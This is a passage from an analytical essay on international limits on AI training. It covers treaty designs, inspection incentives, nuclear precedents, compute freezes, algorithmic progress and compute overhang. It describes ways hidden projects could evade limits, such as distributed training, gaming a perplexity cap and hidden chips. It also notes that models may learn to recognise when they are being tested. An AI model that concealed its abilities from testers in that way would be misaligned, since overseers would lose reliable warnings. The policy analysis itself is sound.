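The AI Futures Project also describes Plan S, an alternative in which governments ban all AI research that needs a lot of compute. Plan S is close to MIRI's proposal and could be easier to enforce than Plan A, because inspectors would only need to confirm that no such research was happening and wouldn't have to see anyone's algorithms.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors as favoring Plan S if the agreement would be stable and more capable AI would add little to safety research, and Plan A if the agreement is likely to break down and more capable AI can safely help while it lasts. They think even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that another dangerous race would follow. MIRI answers that a five-year pause might not be enough, and that leaders who had prepared for a long halt could still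 end it early. Both points are true, but neither makes a long halt more likely to survive.

Plan A is particularly weak if the deal breaks down, because countries keep building data centres throughout and would restart the race with far more chips. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique, leans towards the opposite arrangement, at least to begin with, in which governments would ban new compute and chip plants and capabilities would rise slowly through better software.

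| | New frontier training | New AI chips | Research on better methods | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Forbidden above 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if monitored | Restricted | As long as necessary, perhaps decades |
| Plan A | Allowed below a rising ceiling | Expanded greatly at monitored sites | Mostly public | Until about 2040, or longer |
| Davidson's variant | Allowed, through better software | Frozen | Allowed, with tighter security | Not fixed |

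Davidson admits that software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does, and that the more efficient models might reason in ways people can't read. But he argues persuasively for freezing hardware first, because a government can allow more chips later, whereas reversing a buildout would mean destroying valuable data centres.

Governments could go further and dismantle the chip industry's most advanced plants and machines. MIRI estimates in its draft agreement that a country would then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence, which would give others much longer to intervene. MIRI chose a milder agreement so that people could keep using existing AI. Dismantling would also hurt industries unrelated to AI, because the same plants make processors for phones and laptops. Any chips a state had hidden would also become more important, since nobody could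 build more to stay ahead of them.

### Why rivals would comply

A state that has signed an agreement may still gain by cheating. Suppose its leaders value winning the race at 100, a shared slowdown at 60, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. They see a 10% chance that racing ends in catastrophe. If they cheat and nobody notices, they win unless there is a catastrophe. If the other side catches them, the race restarts and they have an even chance of winning it. The numbers are invented, but they show what matters:

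Cheating with no chance of detection: 0.9 × 100 = 90

Cheating with a two-thirds chance of detection: 0.9 × (1/3 × 100 + 2/3 × 50) = 60

Cheating is clearly better than complying when there are no inspections, but fairly good inspections remove that advantage. If the leaders thought a race had a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, the expected value of cheating even without inspections would be 0.6 × 100 = 60, no more than that of complying. Inspections and fear of AI can therefore partly replace each other.

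Weaker inspections can keep a state compliant if it expects to lose an open race. If it would win only a quarter of the time in a race that followed its being caught cheating, inspections with a 44% chance of catching it are enough. The AI Futures Project takes roughly this view of China, which is behind and would therefore gain from an enforced tie. China's leaders also have reasons to worry about losing control of AI.

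By the same logic, the United States is harder to persuade. According to figures that Forethought cites, Plan A would reduce the US share of the world's compute from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, and raise China's from 8% to 20%. Davidson fears that China could win a race that began after the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project also expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which have the most power to lose.

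Countries other than the United States and China matter less at first, but an agreement can't leave them out for long. In its draft agreement, MIRI estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Plan A would offer other countries data centres, access to the best AI and a share of the wealth it creates. MIRI mentions similar benefits, along with sanctions for countries that refuse to join.

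The AI Futures Project gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies, which would also slow Chinese developers somewhat, and then invite China to do the same.

### What nuclear agreements achieved

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy. The officials who designed the plan thought inspections alone would fail, because civilian reactors and bombs depend on much the same materials and plants. The authority would therefore own or manage the dangerous facilities itself. Inspectors enforcing limits on AI training would face a similar difficulty with chips that can do both training and inference. Keeping those chips at monitored sites is a less drastic response than international ownership.

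The plan failed because the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, also insisted that no country could veto punishment for a violation, which the Soviet Union rejected. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. MIRI's draft avoids the veto dispute by giving the United States and China a veto each, but its council therefore can't punish either of them. The dispute over who goes first could easily return if the United States wants to keep its chip controls until China has proved that it is complying.

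Later agreements were more modest and worked better. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. This is the closest precedent for a limit on FLOP, since both numbers are proxies for how dangerous the result might be. The treaty took 16 years to enter into force, largely because of disputes about verification. A FLOP limit would be harder to verify from abroad, because seismographs in other countries can measure an underground explosion, but no instrument outside a data centre can measure the FLOP of a training run.

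Under START I, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. They exchanged the locations of their weapons and carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. This is the best evidence that intrusive inspections between rivals are politically possible. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and kept a huge secret programme.

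Inspectors under START could make some mistakes, unlike those under an AI agreement, because a few hidden warheads change little when each side has thousands. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside it and North Korea left it. MIRI considers a single superintelligence comparable in danger to a nuclear war, so by its standards an AI agreement with a similar record would be a failure.

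Even successful treaties end. START I and its successor New START together lasted about three decades, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after barely two years of operation. *Introducing Plan A* uses these cases to argue that an AI agreement should aim to finish its work within a decade or two.

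### Sabotage as a way to enforce a limit

States might also restrain each other without a treaty. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set out a strategy for superintelligence based on what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the attempt. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre. Each state doesn't try because it expects to be sabotaged. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

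Critics doubt several of the assumptions. Rivals have to notice the attempt in time, but a training run that will lead to self-improving AI may look like any other, and satellites cannot detect a better algorithm. The sabotage also has to cause a long delay, but a developer can keep copies of its weights elsewhere and move the work to another site. It is also unclear what would count as an attempt at sole control, since every frontier company is trying to get ahead. A state that bombed an American or Chinese data centre on a mistaken suspicion could start a war between nuclear powers.

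Sabotage therefore seems more useful as the last resort in a verified agreement, the role MIRI gives it, than as a replacement for one. Inspectors would give states better evidence of what their rivals were doing, and with an agreed limit, everyone would know in advance which actions might provoke an attack.

Plan A aims to make the threat against data centres safer by placing new ones outside their owners' territory. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need expiring licences from the rival government. If either side broke the deal, both would lose the compute built under it, ideally without either attacking the other's territory.

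Davidson doubts that this would work. AI might improve so fast by then that even a few days' delay in detecting a violation would be too long, and the violator could copy its weights elsewhere before losing its data centres. A third power would also make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up and only China could reach some of its data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

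His main concern is that the injured state might not carry out the threat. It would lose its own data centres in return, and probably its chip plants and robots, which by then could be most of its economy. The fear of retaliation that prevents a first strike in nuclear deterrence would here prevent the punishment, and the injured state might prefer to join the race.

As one remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's industry before any person looked at the evidence. Automatic bombing would also contradict one of the few things that the American and Chinese leaders are said to agree on.

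### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, and China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

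The two governments have announced no limit on training, no inspections and no shared register of chips. MIRI describes a gradual route to the agreement it proposes. In the first stage, both countries promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each starts to track the chips on its own territory. In the second, senior officials get secure channels for talking to each other, and each country tells the other before a major training run. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but most of the first stage is not yet in place. The Chip Security Act, for example, would track American chips only abroad.

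The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972. Plan A requires a working agreement by 2029.

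## How better algorithms and spreading hardware weaken control

Limits on hardware slow AI only to the extent that progress depends on hardware, and history mostly suggests that it does. Sastry and colleagues cite the AI pioneer Rich Sutton, who observed in 2019 that since the 1950s simple methods with more computing power had usually beaten systems built around researchers' own knowledge. But developers also keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If they do so fast enough, then even stopping the growth of the world's compute could delay dangerous AI by only a few months.

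### How long a freeze would delay AI

Better model designs, training methods and data let developers reach a given capability with less computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls these savings algorithmic progress. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If methods have become six times as efficient in a year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP now produces a model that would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year ago.

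Suppose physical compute grows c-fold each year and efficiency grows a-fold, so that effective compute grows ca-fold. A capability that is T years away then needs (ca)^T times today's effective compute. If governments freeze physical compute, only efficiency keeps growing, and the new wait, W, follows from:

a^W = (ca)^T

W = T × ln(ca) ÷ ln(a)

World sales of AI compute have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. With c = 2.5, a freeze would change a five-year wait as follows:

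| Yearly gain in efficiency (a) | Wait under a freeze | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 7.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 6.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 6.1 years | 1.1 years |

The delay is proportional to the time left before the dangerous capability would otherwise arrive, so a freeze gains less time the later it comes. If the capability is only two years away, the four delays shrink to about 20, 12, 8 and 5 months. Gaining Dario Amodei's "extra year or two" would then require efficiency to grow no more than about sixfold a year.

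The delays would be longer if training compute is the better measure of c, because it has grown four- to fivefold a year. With c = 4.5, the delays for a capability five years away range from 6.8 years down to 1.8. But part of the growth in training compute came from longer training runs, and a freeze on chips would not stop developers from lengthening them further.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

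The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It covers only the pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023, so it misses the large gains developers have since made with reinforcement learning.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at the sixfold estimate. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the models' scores on 38 tests, and then separated the effect of compute from that of better methods:

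1. They took three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, Meta used the same methods and data at several sizes, so differences in capability come from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one.
2. They used this slope to subtract the effect of compute from the scores of the best models. What remained was a rise of 0.297 points a year.
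3. They converted that rise back into compute: e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate of the yearly gain depends almost entirely on the slope used in the first step. The slope from the Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of about fourfold a year, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues put the range at 1-fold to 50-fold a year and don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different method, based on the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and estimated 3.5-fold. Their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so it doesn't rule out the higher estimates.

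The figures of 16 and 60 come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it measures how quickly the least training compute any model had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement is 60-fold. The analyst's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

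These higher figures measure efficiency gains by developers matching what somebody else has already done. That is easier than advancing the frontier, because the follower knows the result is possible and can often copy the method. The choice of starting points also inflates the figures. xAI probably used far more compute on its model Grok 3 than the best methods of the time required, so the next developer to match Grok 3 seems to have made an enormous gain in efficiency.

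For a freeze that covers every developer, the better guide is the estimated rate of frontier progress, which favours the figures of threefold and sixfold a year. The catch-up rate matters more for a hidden project trying to reproduce an existing model. The limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement relies on the threefold estimate, at which it would be almost six years before a permitted run could match today's largest. That would fall to 3.5 years at sixfold progress, 2.2 years at 16-fold and 18 months at 60-fold. These times assume that research continues at its present pace, which the draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent. If the higher figures are roughly right, most of the agreement's useful life depends on those restrictions rather than on the FLOP limit.

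### Whether research on algorithms needs more compute

The formula assumes that a freeze does not affect algorithmic progress, but a freeze would probably slow it somewhat, because researchers test their ideas by training models. Some improvements also help only at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as models get larger, so part of the apparent gain from the better algorithm comes from using more compute.

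*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers needed for past improvements. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or that the Chinese company DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could do the same amount of computation in about a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute. These were mostly faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could check with a few steps on a large machine.

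Barnett found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if governments had capped each project at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s. MIRI's draft agreement would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored. Barnett also concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have more than enough chips for this kind of research.

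The study may underestimate how much compute research needs. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and other researchers often do the larger runs that show an idea still works at scale. The study also leaves out everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept secret. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly than those in the sample, who had little reason to save it.

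The compute used to develop each algorithmic innovation has been rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A strict cap on compute would then hinder this research much more than it would have in the past, but a freeze at present levels would not, because OpenAI alone used about 850,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025, enough for hundreds of such projects at once.

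Whitfill and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, the efficiency of algorithms, A, improves at a rate that depends on the compute spent on experiments, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, and λ reflects how much additional experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times that rate. The length of tasks AI can handle then grows in proportion to compute, and if the growth of compute halves, the growth of task length halves too.

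The model was not built for a complete freeze, but it is easy to see what one would do. With E fixed and β set to 1 for illustration, efficiency rises by the same amount every year instead of multiplying. If it was tripling annually before the freeze, it would be 6.5 times as high after five years:

Without the slowdown: 3^5 = 243

With it: 1 + 5 × ln(3) ≈ 6.5

A freeze would then delay AI far longer than the simple formula predicts. Even a milder slowdown delays AI by years in this model. Whitfill and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's forecast of its own spending, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

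Whitfill and colleagues draw their evidence for the link between compute and task length from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They don't consider it decisive, although it fits a straight line well on logarithmic scales. A bigger weakness is that their model leaves out researchers. Adding human researchers changes little because their number grows slowly, and halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of task length by about 45%. AI researchers could change the result more because a developer can copy them, and Whitfill and colleagues say that their model stops working if AI labour starts to drive progress by itself.

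AI may already be speeding up AI research. METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and its compute was growing throughout, so nobody has tested what happens when the supply of new chips stops. A hardware freeze would limit how many automated researchers a company could run, but every gain in efficiency would let it run more of them on the same chips.

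Small changes in this relationship matter more than whether progress is threefold or sixfold a year. Suppose a = 6 and a capability is five years away without a freeze. If the freeze also halves the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency grows 2.4-fold a year, the capability takes 15 years to arrive, a gain of ten years. If AI researchers instead double the pace with or without the freeze, efficiency grows 36-fold a year. The capability then arrives in 3.8 years with a freeze and 3.0 without one, a gain of about nine months.

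### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, which is the clearest evidence so far that capability can rise quickly without enormous training runs. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has contributed most of the recent growth in capability, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

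Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025 Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. OpenAI was short of chips, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve a model than making it bigger.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and calls it bad news for any agreement that relies on checking compute. A reply by Vladimir Nesov is more cautious. "Most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more, and Nesov guesses about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first version of Fable 5. If so, the very best models still need runs above the usual thresholds, at least for now.

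OpenAI had published the pretraining loss of its models in November, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of an unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, then barely changed for most of the next three years. In 2026 it fell below 0.8. METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute than the one before.

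OpenAI didn't say how much compute each model took, and Pachocki credits long-term investments in both research and compute, and to a smaller extent automation. The record therefore doesn't show whether algorithmic progress suddenly jumped, and it can't be used to estimate a. The curve may also be misleading. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. Kaplan's disclosure is the stronger evidence against relying on compute, because it gives an upper limit on the compute as well as a result.

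OpenAI's models have begun solving open problems in mathematics one after another, and Pachocki thinks a similarly rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If that happened, a freeze would take effect just as efficiency began to grow much faster than any of the historical estimates.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Most of Anthropic's new models are now trained with less compute than California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says that relying on this threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the European Union already uses. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more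 than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

Better algorithms soon offset a tenfold cut in a compute threshold. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about two years. At sixfold growth the same drop takes 15 months, and at 16-fold growth ten months. A legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would cover more developers whose models are nowhere near the frontier. That is tolerable for reporting rules, but a ban would forbid more and more ordinary work.

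The limits that OpenAI wants to base partly on perplexity would take better algorithms into account automatically. But pretraining loss says nothing about what reinforcement learning adds later. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of general capability, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
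|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could cheat. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also think further training may be enough to turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably then build something better despite the limit. They would still welcome the proposal as a start.

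Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model with embedded auditors and waiting periods like those Amodei proposes. This is sensible for companies that let auditors in. It is much less useful against a hidden project, because an inspector with only chip records can work out an upper limit on FLOP but not a model's loss or abilities.

The disclosure also lowers the number of chips that could safely go missing under a treaty. Completing a forbidden training run within a year would take about 6,300 hidden H100-equivalents at 10^26 FLOP, but only 630 at 10^25. If a covert project had Anthropic's methods, the 75,000 that China might hide under Plan A would be enough to train a model like most of this year's Claudes in about a month.

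Developing the methods takes more compute than training the model. In one of their calculations, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a developer's research compute and experiments take the rest. A hidden project that had to repeat all of that work would need about ten months. Plan A would remove much of this obstacle by publishing the methods. Another commenter on backslashN's post infers that the pause in Plan A couldn't last as long as hoped. That seems right, though how much shorter the pause would be depends on whether the dangerous models turn out to be the size of this year's Claudes or a hundred times larger.

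### Training spread over many small sites

A project could also avoid a limit on large clusters by dividing the work between small ones. This approach, called distributed training, needs much less traffic than ordinary training:

1. Each site gets a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data.
2. After, for example, 100 updates, each site sends the others the total change in its weights.
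3. The sites average these changes, apply the result to their copies and continue.

The sites exchange data once instead of 100 times, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough. In 2024 a public project used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers across several continents. The run took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Frontier companies and smaller groups have since published better methods, so larger runs are probably possible now.

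Distributed training is a much greater threat to a limit of 10^24 FLOP than to one of 10^26. Four of the 16-chip clusters that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could together reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP in a year. Reaching 10^26 in a year would take about 400 clusters. Somebody would have to buy, house and run them all without attracting attention, and each additional site makes it more likely that an informer will come forward.

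Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, mentions a possible remedy, which is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. Each site has to hold the whole model, and training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight. The memory of sixteen H100s would therefore limit the model to:

1,280 × 10^9 bytes ÷ 16 bytes per weight = 80 billion weights

A model with a trillion weights would need about 200 H100s at every site. Newer chips carry more memory, so without a separate limit, the largest model that fits on a permitted cluster would keep growing. Such a limit wouldn't fully solve the problem, because developers could store the weights less precisely or split a model between sites with some loss of speed, and better algorithms may make an 80-billion-weight model dangerous.

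If a memory limit isn't enough, governments could lower the size limit on permitted clusters, ask internet providers to look for regular bursts of traffic between clusters, or rely on intelligence agencies to find hidden projects. A lower size limit would mean inspecting more people. A competent project could disguise its traffic, and nobody can guarantee that intelligence agencies would succeed.

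### Which losses of control governments could reverse

Barnett's 2026 paper asks whether governments that aren't ready to halt AI now would still be able to do so later. It describes 15 developments that could take the option away and judges how hard each would be to undo:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new types of AI, or gains from running models for longer; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of its weights; the release of a model that can survive without people |
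| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; distributed training; the failure of restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; changes in relations between states |
| Reversible | Ways to deceive chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; a lack of enforcement |

These are one researcher's judgements, but there is a good reason for the broad pattern. Smugglers' customers can return chips, inspectors can seize them, and within several years the chips are too old to matter much, but nobody can withdraw a published method. Distributed training is also published knowledge, so it is less obvious why it should be easier to reverse than other algorithms. The best explanation is that governments can respond to it by tightening the rules for small clusters, but such rules don't help once a single consumer graphics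 card can train a dangerous model.

Better algorithms and spreading hardware also make each other's effects worse. Missing chips are a small problem while a dangerous model takes 100,000 of them, but they become a large one if better algorithms cut that number to 1,000. A government might therefore be losing control even if the number of missing chips stays the same.

Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" models broadly, as those that could cause a catastrophe themselves, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. He thinks existing models don't meet this definition, which is why he would let people keep running them. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI is responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If today's best models already meet the definition, governments have missed the easiest time to act and would have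 to monitor inference too.

Monitoring inference would be far harder than monitoring training, because inspectors would have to find and watch clusters small enough to fit in an office. They would need to do this even if the developer had promised to delete the model.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

An inspector can watch a chip go into a shredder and cross its serial number off a list. But model weights are a file, so an inspector who sees one copy destroyed still doesn't know whether others exist. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

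Ordinary training makes the problem worse because developers run many copies of the model on different chips at once and save it regularly in case something fails. A frontier model has therefore existed in many places by the time training ends. Complete, tamper-proof records of the training would help, but an attacker might still reconstruct the weights from a chip's power use or other physical signals. The developer is the most likely attacker because its staff control the building.

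An honest company that deleted every copy of its model would still have no way to convince a rival government. The rival would have to assume that a copy survived, and might keep its own model for that reason. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Until it is solved, he would at least have governments monitor what the developer runs and watch for signs that the weights are being transferred out. Monitoring would still miss any copy made before it began.

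An agreement not to train a dangerous model is therefore much easier to verify than an agreement to give one up. Inspectors can check that no one is training such a model by watching a limited number of large sites, but to confirm that one has been given up, they would need proof that no copy of it remains anywhere.

### Why there may be no clear warning

To stop in time, governments need to know where the limit is, but they might find out only after passing it. Barnett argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to test whether a model could set off dangerous AI development on its own.

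OpenAI's record supports this. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics began at about 0.76, which is not much higher. He also expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested, which would make warnings from those tests less reliable.

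Outsiders might instead watch for a sudden acceleration in published results. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the pace of AI progress doubled. Their method usually detected the change within two or three months, which would be early enough to be useful if the acceleration lasted for years. But it also gave a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. Public results also lag, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. According to thezvi, the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer once unreleased models are included.

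Barnett concludes that governments should act early, with measures that don't yet restrict AI development. Governments would trace existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. They would also keep chipmaking concentrated in a few countries, fund research on monitoring, require developers to report on their models' abilities, and begin exchanging information with rivals. Most of these measures are fairly cheap and would be useful even if no one ever halted AI development.

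Barnett's measures would not slow algorithmic progress, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse. They would preserve the ability to find and monitor large groups of chips, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous model would keep falling. To stop that too, governments would have to restrict research before they had decided that a halt was necessary. Such restrictions would be burdensome and hard to justify without a warning, which may never come.

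## What happens when a limit ends

A limit on training can end on schedule, lapse under a new government or collapse because somebody breaks it. If factories keep making AI chips while the limit is in force, developers will have much more hardware when it ends than when it began. This stockpile is called a compute overhang. Critics of pauses worry that developers would use it to advance very quickly, leaving less time to study the most dangerous systems than if nobody had paused.

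AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates overhang with a hypothetical worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so developers can train models with far more compute than before as soon as it ends.

Unused algorithms can pile up too. Plan A would make companies publish even the methods it bans as too dangerous, and Forethought points out that a country breaking the deal could start using all of them almost immediately. Governments could destroy the extra chips but not the methods. The gains from chips and methods also multiply, so a developer with 100 times as many chips and methods 100 times as efficient would have 10,000 times the effective compute.

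### Whether a jump would follow, and whether it would be worse

A ban on training would remove one reason to buy chips, but chip owners could still sell inference. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference at the end of 2025. Chip sales would therefore probably grow more slowly, but they would be unlikely to stop unless governments limited them too.

There is little historical evidence for a jump after a limit ends. AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had advanced rapidly after an important input accumulated, and found no clear example. Land speed records came closest, but *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* notes that the rapid growth didn't last and that few people worked on the problem. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives a similar example, the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because many homes and offices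 already had computers and modems, but this was rapid adoption rather than rapid invention. None of these technologies could help design its own successor, so they are weak evidence about AI either way.

Even if a jump follows, it might not be more dangerous than steady progress. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tests this with a mathematical model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan assumes that AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research.

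Suppose developers pause for 12 months at the start and learn nothing about safety. They resume with four times as much compute, and by Gan's formula they need about 11 months instead of 18 to finish. The year-long pause delays the finish by only five months. But the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, because the model in use during the pause is fairly safe and developers afterwards spend less time running each of the more dangerous ones. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because people then spend the whole pause running a dangerous model.

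The result depends on the assumption in Gan's model that a given advance in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a day, which critics of pauses would reject. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, for example because nobody has time to test one model before training the next, the early pause could raise the risk too. That seems likely when progress is extremely fast, so the size of the speed-up matters a great deal.

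### How fast the jump could be

In July 2026 Forethought estimated this speed-up for Plan A, which holds back software from about 2030 while the world keeps building data centres. The danger is a burst of progress in which AI systems improve AI software, with little need for new chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes such a burst about five times as fast. Forethought expects compute to grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040:

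2033: 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, so a one-year burst takes about 15 days

2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as fast, so it takes about 14 hours

All the inputs are estimates or assumptions. Nobody has observed a burst of this kind, and the one-year starting point is only an example. The growth figures come from the Plan A scenario, in which compute grows fivefold a year until 2034. At today's 2.5-fold growth, compute would be only about 16 times as high after three years, and the burst would take about 53 days. The scenario gives a range of growth rates for the rest of the 2030s, and across that range the burst in 2040 would take between six hours and two days.

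The fivefold figure matters more. Gan's assumption about research speed works out at 3.2-fold for each tenfold rise in compute, and a twofold figure gives a much slower burst:

| Speed-up for each tenfold rise in compute | Burst in 2033 | Burst in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3.2-fold | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 2-fold | 3 months | 23 days |

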